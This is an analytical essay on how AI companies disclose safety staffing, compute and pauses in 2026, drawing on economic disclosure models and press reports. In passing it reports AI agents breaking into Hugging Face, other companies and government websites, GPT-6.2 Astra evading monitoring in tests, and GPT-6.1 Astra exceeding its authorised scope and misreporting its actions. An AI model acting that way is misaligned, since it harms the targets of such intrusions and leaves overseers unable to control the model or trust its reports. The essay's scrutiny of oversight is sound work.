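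OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, so the claim that it simply carried on needs some qualification. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, a spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models don't become "more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The pause shows that the company sometimes slows down, but not that it slows down enough, which Robinson disputes.

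Robinson also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft fly safely, running nuclear reactors without a meltdown, or helping the financial system grow without collapsing. A headcount would not show whether staff have such experience. Robinson can't have known all of OpenAI's thousands of employees, but he worked on safety there for years and would probably have met some of these experts if they had an important role in launches.

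In a response that thezvi quotes, OpenAI employee Joshua Achiam agreed with the central point, calling it "substantial and correct" that safety engineering from other fields had not taken enough root in AI. His agreement is stronger support than an outside critic's because he works at the company he was criticising. Another employee, roon, defended OpenAI's practice of releasing models and learning from what happens, and called it a massive success.

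In an interview with the American broadcaster NPR, published in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson explains what he thinks is missing with the example of a tired aircraft mechanic who ticks the wrong box. Airlines have further checks that catch the mistake before it causes a crash. These checks take staff and time that would be unnecessary if nobody made mistakes, so a company under pressure to launch may be tempted to cut them.

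On alignment, though, Robinson told Klein that "we don't know how," and that the problem was not a lack of resources or effort. If he is right, doubling the alignment budget would not necessarily bring a solution closer. This doesn't contradict Leike's complaint in 2024 that his team was short of compute, because researchers can lack both the chips to test their ideas and an idea that works.

OpenAI also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. Future system cards could partly test the claim about evaluators, which will look credible if the next few cards report longer testing periods, more evaluators or better access.

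### Dates, versions and named models

Such checks are possible because a system card has a date and applies to a named model. Altman's August remark about shifting "a lot" of compute specified neither a period nor a model. OpenAI says in the Astra card that the new monitoring covers all of Astra's tool use outside the company. If an incident later showed that some of this use went unmonitored, that statement would be false.

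OpenAI also keeps a log of its changes to the card. On 9 September it added a clearer warning that a test without failures doesn't prove that a model is reliable in other settings, and removed a chart it thought was confusing. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had configured the original tests wrongly. Executives rarely correct interviews this way. But OpenAI doesn't reproduce the old text in the log, so seeing the removed chart requires an earlier copy of the card.

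Successive cards can show a company's models getting worse as well as better. In the card for two later models, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that both had become less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) before it made adjustments, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring in some tests. These admissions are more credible than praise, because a company has little to gain from inventing them. OpenAI also claims in the card to have applied its "strongest safeguards yet", but that phrase doesn't specify how strength is measured.

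Developers change their tests, which limits comparisons between cards. OpenAI warns that scores in older cards are generally not directly comparable with its latest results. It also increased the types of misalignment it tracks from 6 to 11, so a rise in flags from one card to the next could come from tracking more types.

Testing time is easier to compare across cards because days remain the same unit when a company updates its methods. If OpenAI reported the days, staff and level of access for each outside evaluator at every launch, readers could see whether testing time grew as the models became more capable.

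## When companies choose to disclose

Developers mostly decide for themselves whether and when to report testing days, staff or compute. Economists have studied voluntary disclosure since the early 1980s, and their models help interpret both a published figure and a refusal to give one.

### Why silence can count as bad news

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) study sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it at no cost. These sellers may keep quiet but can't lie. Under these conditions, buyers learn nearly everything, because they assume the worst of a seller who says nothing.

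An invented example shows why. Five developers put 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of their compute into safety. Outsiders know the five numbers but not which developer has which, and they think better of a developer with a higher share.

1. If all five stay silent, outsiders credit each with the average, 6%. The companies at 8% and 10% look better if they publish, so they do.
2. The three silent companies now average 4%, so the company at 6% publishes too.
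3. The last two average 3%, so the company at 4% publishes.
4. Only the company at 2% is still silent, and outsiders can work out its figure.

Economists call this unravelling. In March 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic declined to give Mint's columnist their safety headcounts, and xAI didn't reply. By this reasoning, readers should have concluded that all four had hardly any safety staff. That would have been a mistake, since Glass.ai had found 119 people at Anthropic from public sources alone. At least one of the assumptions must fail for safety resources.

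### Why safety figures don't unravel

In these models, sellers can't publish a false figure. If the company at 2% could claim 10% without being caught, outsiders would discount every claim, and an honest company at 10% would gain little from publishing. False safety figures are almost that hard to catch, and a company can change its figure a good deal without lying by choosing how to define safety work. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, which could make claims easier to verify. But thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators aren't getting the full access they were promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

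Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) added a cost of publishing, such as revealing information that helps a competitor. Suppose publishing hurts each of the five developers as much as losing 2.5 percentage points from its apparent safety share. The companies at 8% and 10% still publish. The company at 6% does not, because outsiders assume a silent company is at 4%, so publishing would gain it only 2 points, less than the 2.5 it would lose. Outsiders then can't tell whether a silent company is at 2% or at 6%.

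For safety resources, this cost comes mainly from disclosing detailed breakdowns, so Verrecchia's argument explains missing breakdowns better than missing headcounts. A company that only fears its number would look low doesn't face this cost, and readers are right to hold its silence against it.

A company may also stay silent because it doesn't have the figure, as Ronald Dye pointed out in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose there are ten developers, two at each of the five levels, and one of each pair has never calculated its share. Those five have to stay silent, and outsiders can't distinguish them from companies that know they are at 2% or 4% and choose not to disclose it. The seven silent companies average about 5.1%, so a company at 4% looks better if it stays silent.

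Dye's condition may well have held for some headcounts in March, because a company whose engineers split their time might never have counted its safety staff. It was less plausible for Anthropic, which knew enough to call a headcount of 119 materially too low. It also becomes less plausible each time a company publishes something. Anthropic has now shown that it can calculate safety's share of its research compute, so if it stopped publishing that figure, readers could reasonably suspect that the share had fallen.

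Unravelling also requires outsiders to agree that a higher number is better. thezvi took the cost of OpenAI's monitoring as a good sign, while Mollick took it as a bad one.

Job candidates could put some pressure on companies to publish. Amodei writes that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. If recruits started asking what share of compute goes to safety, rivals would have a reason to answer. thezvi likes this approach but worries that candidates may cite such practices to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much the practices matter in recruiting.

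### The disclosures of 2026

The table puts statements about safety resources next to events that might have prompted them.

| Date in 2026 | Statement about safety resources | Incidents, launches, legislation and share sales |
|---|---|---|
| March | Three developers decline to give safety headcounts; xAI doesn't reply | None |
| April | Anthropic puts the compute for one safety experiment at roughly $18,000 | Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos model; a share sale looks possible from October |
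| June | None | Amodei calls for mandatory testing |
| 21 July | None | OpenAI announces that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 30 July | None | Anthropic reports that Claude models broke into three organisations |
| 5 August | None | Meta's Muse model breaks into another company during a test |
| 18 August | OpenAI: monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in some training |
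| 31 August | Anthropic: roughly 150 product engineers moved, starting in April | Anthropic describes changes since its July disclosure |
| 3 September | OpenAI: monitoring of customers has a "significant compute cost" | OpenAI releases Astra |
| 12 September | Amodei: "a substantial fraction of our efforts" | Anthropic has already submitted a draft prospectus |
| 17 September | Anthropic: 6% of R&D compute, and 12% of the AI-led part | California's governor orders new safety recommendations; a federal bill proposes a ban on superintelligence |
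| 18 September | None | Google reports that Gemini broke into three companies in May |
| 28 September | None | OpenAI halts the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Autumn | OpenAI: time spent on safety research up 77% from January to September | None |
| 19 November | None | Anthropic's shares start trading |
| 30 November | Amodei: dozens of staff moved to safety, over 100 more moving | Anthropic delays training its next model |

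Most of the incident dates come from a list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The spring and early summer entries show that the companies were already thinking about regulation and share sales. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic could go public as early as October. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covered Amodei's call for mandatory tests.

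Anthropic's April figure of $18,000 is a small exception to the silence before July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine Claude agents worked on a safety research problem for more than 800 hours in total and recovered 97% of a performance gap. Two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. The $18,000 figure showed how cheaply Anthropic's product could do research, but not how much the company spent on safety overall.

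### Selective timing or higher spending?

Critics have accused the companies of making safety statements when it suits them. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that it was "very suspicious timing" to ask for slower development just as cheaper Chinese models were undercutting American ones. She also thinks the companies' concern about risk is genuine. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions the view that Amodei's September essay was a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's share sale, though he takes the essay at face value. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had by then confidentially submitted its draft prospectus.

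These complaints were about calls to slow down, but someone could make the same charge about resource figures, and the dates seem to support it. OpenAI and Anthropic refused to give headcounts in March, and both published percentages within two months of OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. However, a company that started spending more after an incident would also have more to report, so each disclosure has to be judged separately.

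OpenAI's spending on monitoring very probably rose. OpenAI wrote that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the workloads it considered riskiest and had not covered all training and inference with tools. The new requirement covers much more. OpenAI couldn't have given the 20% figure in March, because it describes a system the company set up later. But the August announcement has no figure for the old monitoring, so readers can't tell how much spending increased.

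Some of the extra spending would probably have come without the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI called the new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The company also pointed to Astra, which it said had played no part in the attack. According to Forlini, OpenAI's safety framework had already committed it to pausing development if a model reached the critical level. In July, OpenAI had described an earlier case in which it paused access to an internal model that behaved badly, wrote new tests and then restored access under monitoring.

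Anthropic's 6% and 12% figures come from a week that ended on 20 July, the day before OpenAI's announcement and ten days before Anthropic's own, so higher spending after the incidents can't explain them. The incidents may explain why Anthropic published the figures in September, though. The choice of week is a little odd, because the same release gave August figures for AI-led research and for Anthropic's agents. Anthropic may have needed longer to sort the compute. The July week may also have been flattering, which readers could check only with figures for other weeks.

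Anthropic began moving the 150 engineers in April, soon after it had declined to give a headcount, and published the number almost five months later in a post about its response to the incidents. This wasn't dishonest, since companies don't usually announce internal transfers, but Anthropic gave the figure when it was under criticism.

**The November transfers.** Amodei published his essay too late to raise the price of Anthropic's shares in the offering. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company had already raised $81 billion when its shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before the essay. But a company that expected a training delay to worry investors would have preferred to announce it after the sale. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, so investors evidently weren't put off, though a single day's price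 can move for many reasons. The date is compatible with opposite motives, so it is weak evidence for either.

Amodei said that no specific incident or concern had caused the November delay, but the events of the summer may still be relevant. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had given the Hugging Face attack as one of two reasons for slowing down, and had urged every frontier developer to act as if they had been attacked themselves.

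The case that spending rose is strongest for OpenAI, and the case that a company waited for a good moment to publish is strongest for Anthropic. Both explanations can be true of the same company, because it can increase its safety work for good reasons and still choose which part of it to talk about, and when.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Figures from before July would help most in judging whether effort really increased. OpenAI's series on its researchers' documented time starts in January and grows faster after July, which supports a real increase.

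OpenAI could do the same for compute by reporting what share of its total compute went to monitoring in June and in September. A rise from 1% to 4% would show that the share had increased. If it had been 4% in both months, the August announcement would have described compute that OpenAI was already using for monitoring.

Companies that reported on fixed dates couldn't choose when to disclose. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic plans to publish its new measurements regularly. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also suggested other developers could publish comparable ones. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that OpenAI promised regular reports the day before, though these will cover unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, not resources. "Regularly" is a weaker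 commitment than a date, because a company that has promised figures on the first day of each quarter can't skip a bad quarter unnoticed.

Anthropic already keeps a dated record of its safety goals, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, which preserves the original wording of goals it has completed or changed. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match everyone in its bug bounty programme combined. It reports finishing on 6 October. Readers can compare the goal with the claimed result, but the goal didn't specify an amount of staff or compute. Anthropic could add these amounts to each entry.

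Announced increases don't show the overall trend unless companies also report decreases. Suppose a developer uses 6%, 8%, 5% and 7% of its compute for safety in four successive quarters. It could announce a rise from 6% to 8% and later a rise from 5% to 7%. Both announcements would be true, but a reader who remembered only the two increases might think the share had grown by 4 percentage points, when it had grown by 1.

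Anthropic's August statement about product teams returning to their previous work is the closest thing to a reported decrease in safety staffing. Anthropic presented the change as the successful end of a project. That may be fair, but to know how many people work on safety, readers need the number who left as well as the number who joined.

### Figures given once and cuts nobody announced

OpenAI's 2023 pledge is the clearest example of a company promising a specific amount without later reporting how much it delivered. The company's reply to the senators a year later didn't include that figure.

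The 20% for monitoring is much more recent. OpenAI called it a current estimate and promised a blog post with more details, but it gave no new number in the Astra system card two weeks later. OpenAI updates other figures quickly. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI agents a day in mid-August, and the company's figure for October was $2,400. If OpenAI can track the cost of each researcher's agents, it can probably track the cost of its monitors too.

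Cuts are harder to find, because companies tend to announce new safety teams but leave others to report when those teams close. OpenAI introduced the Superalignment team in a blog post, but the public learned that it had ended from departing staff and the press. In October 2024, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI, wrote as he left that the company was moving the members of his AGI Readiness team to other teams.

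A resignation alone doesn't show that a team has shrunk. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* reported Mrinank Sharma's February 2026 exit, based on his farewell post. Anthropic may have replaced him, and the team may have grown since.

The companies' record on incidents suggests that they could keep a cut to safety spending or staffing quiet. According to KTVU, Google disclosed Gemini's break-ins four months after they happened, and only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Kahn reports that OpenAI failed to disclose an incident in which its agents took over a German wiki page. Later in September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents from the previous six months, according to Scripps News. Victims and journalists can sometimes detect a break-in, but they can't see a manager move three researchers from safety to a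 product team, so the absence of reports about such moves is weak evidence that there weren't any.

### The companies without figures

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no safety figure in the table. Google and Meta both had incidents of their own, so an incident isn't enough to make a company publish. OpenAI and Anthropic, which did publish, were both preparing to sell shares to the public. That fits the charge of selective timing, but two companies are too few to establish a pattern, and OpenAI's incident drew far more attention than Google's or Meta's.

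Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that the Chinese developer ByteDance has set up an Alignment & Preparedness team, but the team's existence doesn't show how many people work on it.

OpenAI and Anthropic published different measures, so their disclosures have put little pressure on the companies that stayed silent. In the example with five developers, outsiders could compare the published shares and work out where a silent company must rank. They can't do that with OpenAI's monitoring overhead and Anthropic's share of research compute. If OpenAI also published safety's share of its R&D compute, with a similar definition and period to Anthropic's, readers could start asking Google, Meta and xAI why they hadn't published theirs.

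## How the statements compare with actions and outside evidence

Outsiders can't rank OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety figures against each other, but they can compare the figures with what the companies did. Both companies slowed some of their work in the second half of 2026. Researchers have also counted the companies' safety publications and scored how well they kept earlier promises.

### Three decisions to slow down

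OpenAI first slowed down after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each workload before letting it resume. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and delayed its largest planned run for longer. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, puts this delay at a few weeks.

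OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations during the pause. Altman said the company still expected to ship new models soon and that the pause would affect later releases, according to The Next Web. OpenAI released Astra 16 days after announcing the pause, so it may have lost few sales in the short term.

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in how it reported its actions to users. It was better than earlier models at persisting with difficult tasks. OpenAI expects to reuse the model's base for more reinforcement learning and for new GPT-6 models, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает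 выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), so it did not lose everything it had spent on training.

This decision was separate from a pause a few days earlier, when OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that training was to resume only when the company was confident it had additional safeguards. InfoCity writes that the training pause did not affect GPT-6.1 Astra.

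Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Amodei wrote that the company wanted time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. He promised to extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches.

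| Decision | What the company gave up | What continued | What outsiders could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause, August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; more time on its largest run | Smaller training runs, evaluations, the launch of Astra | OpenAI's announcement, after the two weeks were over |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Sales of a model due in October | Work on new models from the same base | The model's absence from the market |
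| Anthropic's pretraining delay, November | At least six weeks of progress on its next model | Sales and releases of other models | A passage in the prospectus, then Amodei's essay |

The shelved model is the easiest of the three to check, because customers can see whether a model is on sale, though they still rely on OpenAI's account of why it was shelved. Training happens inside a company's data centres, so outsiders can't see when it stops or starts. OpenAI's August announcement gave the length of the training pause but no dates.

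Anthropic's delay is just as hard to observe. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and nobody outside will see pretraining begin. It still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and warned that such delays could hold back revenue and leave the company behind its competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

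The prospectus disclosed the delay more than three weeks before trading began, which weakens the suspicion that Anthropic hid it until it had sold its shares. But the prospectus and Amodei's essay give slightly different reasons for the delay. According to both articles, the prospectus said the purpose was to protect against theft. Amodei's essay added alignment. Without a breakdown of the work, it would be a mistake to count all six weeks as time for alignment research.

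### The dispute over motives

thezvi regards OpenAI's August measures as more than cheap talk, provided that the company does what it announced. He concedes that outsiders can't verify how much they slowed OpenAI down. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that a slowdown should give a developer enough time to meet a safety standard, instead of lasting a fixed number of weeks. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom also thought the effort looked genuine, but told Axios that its durability would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

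Joshua Saxe called OpenAI's pause rational self-interest, which he found reassuring because it meant the public didn't have to rely on enlightened leadership. thezvi answers that OpenAI had long been less cautious than even its own interest required, so its correction doesn't show that the incentives work well. He still gives the company credit, because no one can expect a developer to act cautiously at great sacrifice if it won't do so when little sacrifice is needed.

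Saxe's argument is strong for the two-week pause, which OpenAI used to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. The argument is somewhat weaker for the largest run, which OpenAI also held back to gather evidence that its models were aligned. A company worried only about break-ins could have restarted that run once it had fixed its security.

Self-interest can also explain part of the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, because customers don't want a model that goes beyond its instructions and then misreports what it did. But Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and persisting when a task gets difficult. The new model had improved on persistence, so OpenAI gave up something that customers would have valued.

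Anthropic's delay looks less like a reaction to an emergency. In August the company cited a 186-page risk report and argued that its safeguards were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down. By late October it had decided to delay anyway. Amodei attributed the decision to a higher standard of safety, but protecting model weights from theft also benefits Anthropic commercially, since they are among its most valuable property. The time spent on alignment would be stronger evidence of a sacrifice for safety if outsiders could separate it from the rest of the delay.

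The blog Tech Trenches suspects that the six-week delay in November was promotional. In October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of a lead of several months. The blog complains that this four-month delay got a defensive post long afterward, while the six-week delay came with proposals for legislation and news coverage. It adds that investors didn't treat the six-week delay as a cost. But the rise in Anthropic's share price that day is a poor test, because the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes, which forced some funds to buy it.

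How much Anthropic gave up by delaying training depends on how fast it would otherwise have moved. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would use up half its lead. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, stopping all work for six weeks would lose as much progress as stopping for twelve weeks at the old pace. The actual loss is smaller because Anthropic delayed only the pretraining of one model.

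A company can also be sincere about slowing down but spend the time on the wrong work. Nathan Calvin warned against assuming that good safety work consists only of whatever would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that better monitoring and more secure test environments are useful but don't address the fundamental issue.

Rodriguez calls OpenAI's pause expensive and admirable, but notes that the company later released Astra even though outside testers had told it that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe. The two decisions together are better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than either one alone. The company was willing to delay some training for safety, but not to withhold Astra until testers could reach a conclusion.

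### Why a pause doesn't reveal a budget

A pause can show that a company preferred safety work to a few weeks of progress on one occasion, but not how much it normally spends on safety.

A long pause may be a sign of low spending earlier. Suppose two developers find the same flaws in their test environments, and the repairs take 800 engineer-days. A company with 200 security engineers can finish in 4 days, while one with 20 needs 40. The smaller team's company appears to sacrifice more because it had invested less. This fits thezvi's view that the whole industry had underinvested in alignment.

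Pausing one project also frees chips and people for other projects, which may not be about safety. Anthropic used its delay to move technical staff to safety work, which increased its safety investment, but the length of the delay doesn't show by how much.

Some slowdowns change how a company uses its resources without adding to them. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, except for safety, security and alignment work. Safety researchers will therefore get two weeks with the best model before capabilities researchers do, even if they get no more staff or compute. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety.

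OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) cites the company's training pause and GPT-6.1 Astra as evidence that it is pacing development. It also describes wider monitoring than in August, covering all internal deployments in which OpenAI's frontier models use tools. If the monitoring overhead is still about 20%, it now applies to more kinds of work, so OpenAI is probably spending more on monitoring. However, the company doesn't say how much compute it monitors.

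### Counting published research

Outsiders can count a company's published research without its help. One researcher collected all 59 posts on OpenAI's blog (2016–2025), all 86 on Anthropic's (2021–2025) and all 233 papers in Google DeepMind's publication index, which began in 2023. An AI model used each title to estimate the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. The researcher rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to each company's share of safety items over time.

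Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell markedly at Anthropic. The curves were highly uncertain, and the companies' 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did. The researcher concluded that someone judging only recent output might rank OpenAI and Anthropic equally, but questioned how closely publications reflect the effort behind them.

The decline in safety's share of Anthropic's posts may come partly from where the company publishes. The collection apparently left out Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, which carries many safety posts that don't appear on its main site. For example, if 8 of 20 posts on the main site were about safety and the other blog had 15 more safety posts, safety's share would be 40% on the main site but 66% overall. If safety researchers moved more of their posts to the other blog, the measured share would fall even though they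 published just as much.

Google DeepMind publishes many scientific papers unrelated to its Gemini models, which lowers safety's share of its publications even if the company does just as much safety work. The analysis also counts a blog post on a company's front page and a paper in an index as one item each, though they represent different amounts of work.

Safety's share of a company's publications differs from its share of spending mainly because companies keep most of their research on building more capable models secret. Suppose a company runs 1,000 projects of equal cost, 50 of them on safety. It publishes half of the safety projects and 2% of the others, which produces 25 safety papers and 19 other papers. Safety then makes up 57% of its publications but only 5% of its spending. If the company starts publishing 10% of its other projects, safety's share of publications drops to 21%,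 even though spending hasn't changed.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reviewed only the safety research that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It included papers on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. It found 80 papers and sorted them into nine approaches. It also listed two newer approaches that outside researchers had explored but the companies had not published on.

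Eighty papers is a numerator with no denominator, so the count can't give safety's share of research. It is more useful for showing which problems the companies worked on. The researchers also asked what incentives companies had to pursue each approach, including reputation, regulation and whether the work made products more useful. Three areas had few or no papers and little prospect of stronger incentives:

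- model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in order to study them;
- multi-agent safety, which concerns risks from several AI systems acting together;
- safety by design, which aims to build safety into a system from the start.

Work in these areas would be more informative than research a company needs for its products anyway. In 2026, Anthropic trained a model on tasks that allowed cheating. This experiment resembles research on model organisms, which suggests that one of the gaps has narrowed. OpenAI's November post describes tests of whether its models can contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. These tests are relevant to multi-agent safety, but a count of papers would miss them because they are internal security tests.

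Some safety work should stay unpublished because details of a defence can help an attacker get around it. A company that moved its researchers from alignment papers to secret security projects might therefore seem to be doing less safety work, even though its staff and spending had not changed.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on how well they had kept these commitments.

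The study turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. Two researchers each scored every company on every indicator, making 480 decisions each. They agreed on 75.6% of these, and the whole team settled the rest. A company got a point if, by the end of 2024, it had published enough evidence to show that it met the indicator.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Meta scored 66.7%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. xAI had not signed the commitments, so it has no score.

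One indicator covered the companies' promise to empower their "trust and safety" teams. To get the point, a company had to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources, the authority to deal with risks, or both. Only Google and Inflection passed, and they did so on the basis of their teams' authority, not a published budget or headcount. The teams assessed models before launch and could use a full range of tools against malicious users.

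Scores were especially low for protecting model weights. Eleven companies got no points, and no company got full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary but 22.9% in their results; the lower figure fits the scores they report for individual companies. Anthropic and two other companies tied for the highest score, 66.7%. Nearly two years later, Anthropic delayed pretraining to protect its weights better, so its high score for disclosure evidently didn't mean that the work was finished.

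Wang and colleagues used only information that the companies had deliberately published, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so their scores depend on the companies' own statements. A company that protected its weights well but said nothing for security reasons could get zero, while another could get a point for a published description that nobody had checked. They acknowledge that companies may keep commitments without publishing evidence, and that most of the commitments didn't require them to publish any.

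OpenAI passed the indicator for advancing AI safety research, although Fortune had reported in May 2024 that its Superalignment team never got close to the fifth of the company's compute it had been promised. Under the scoring rules, a press report could not lower the score. The two findings are compatible because the indicator covered only whether OpenAI had advanced safety research, not how much compute it had spent on it.

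Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the promise changed anything, because a company might have done the same work without it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, for instance after six months, what they did to meet each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

### Commitments that companies rewrite

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections without having fully kept that promise.

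Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had changed its approach in an October 2024 revision. It later added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would trigger level 4. Obsolete countered that the original promise had also covered tests to give early warning of those capabilities. Anthropic's main list of policy versions didn't explicitly mention the removal. A document linked from the same page did, so the change was public but easy to miss.

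Anthropic made a larger change openly in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Under the rewritten policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework similarly allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Both companies have a real reason for such clauses, since a developer that stops alone may lose the lead to a less careful rival. But the clauses make the commitments weakest under intense competition, when a company also has the most to gain from neglecting safety.

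Changing a pledge openly is more honest than leaving it in place and ignoring it, and it lets outsiders compare the old and new versions. Still, employees may have joined the company, and customers may have chosen it, because of the original pledge. If a company can revise its promises at will, its promise to pause next year is weak evidence that it will do so.

Anthropic's rewritten policy may not have required its delay in November, because by Amodei's own account of the race, the company probably had no large lead. Anthropic therefore seems to have done more than it had promised, nine months after it reduced the promise. thezvi reads its prospectus as saying that it won't pace development alone, and as playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic gave investors this cautious message when it was already planning a delay that its competitors hadn't matched.

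### Different measures of the same company

These kinds of evidence often suggest different conclusions because they measure different things. At Anthropic, the share of blog posts about safety fell and the company weakened its pause pledge, but it later moved staff to safety work and delayed a model. The share of posts depends on what the company chooses to publish, the pledge covered future decisions, and the delay was a single decision. None of this contradicts Anthropic's statement that safety work used 6% of its R&D compute in one week of July.

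Company statements and outside evidence agree most closely on the rough size of safety work. Glass.ai counted safety staff at no more than 3.4% of employees across four developers, and Anthropic's figure for safety was 6% of its R&D compute. These shares measure different things, but both suggest that identifiable safety work is a small part of what these companies do.

The evidence on OpenAI conflicts most for 2024. OpenAI had the highest score for published evidence on its White House commitments, and safety's share of its blog posts was rising over the longer period. But in 2024 it also disbanded the team it had announced with its largest safety pledge. Someone who relied on OpenAI's publications would have missed the compute shortage that team members described to journalists.

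## Legal consequences and independent checks

California now has a law against misleading statements about catastrophic AI risk. It had none in 2024, when members of the Superalignment team complained that OpenAI had refused them compute. Anthropic has also sold shares to the public, so investors can sue it over what it told them. The table lists the four US laws most likely to apply to a false figure for safety staff, compute or spending.

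| Law | Statements it covers | Does intent matter? | Who can act | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities Act of 1933, Section 11 | The registration statement for a share sale, including the prospectus | No, for the company | Investors who bought the shares | Damages, limited by the offering price |
| Rule 10b-5, under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 | Any statement connected with buying or selling shares | Yes, the speaker must have known or been reckless | Investors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Damages or fines |
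| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk from a developer's models, and how it manages that risk | Partly: reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
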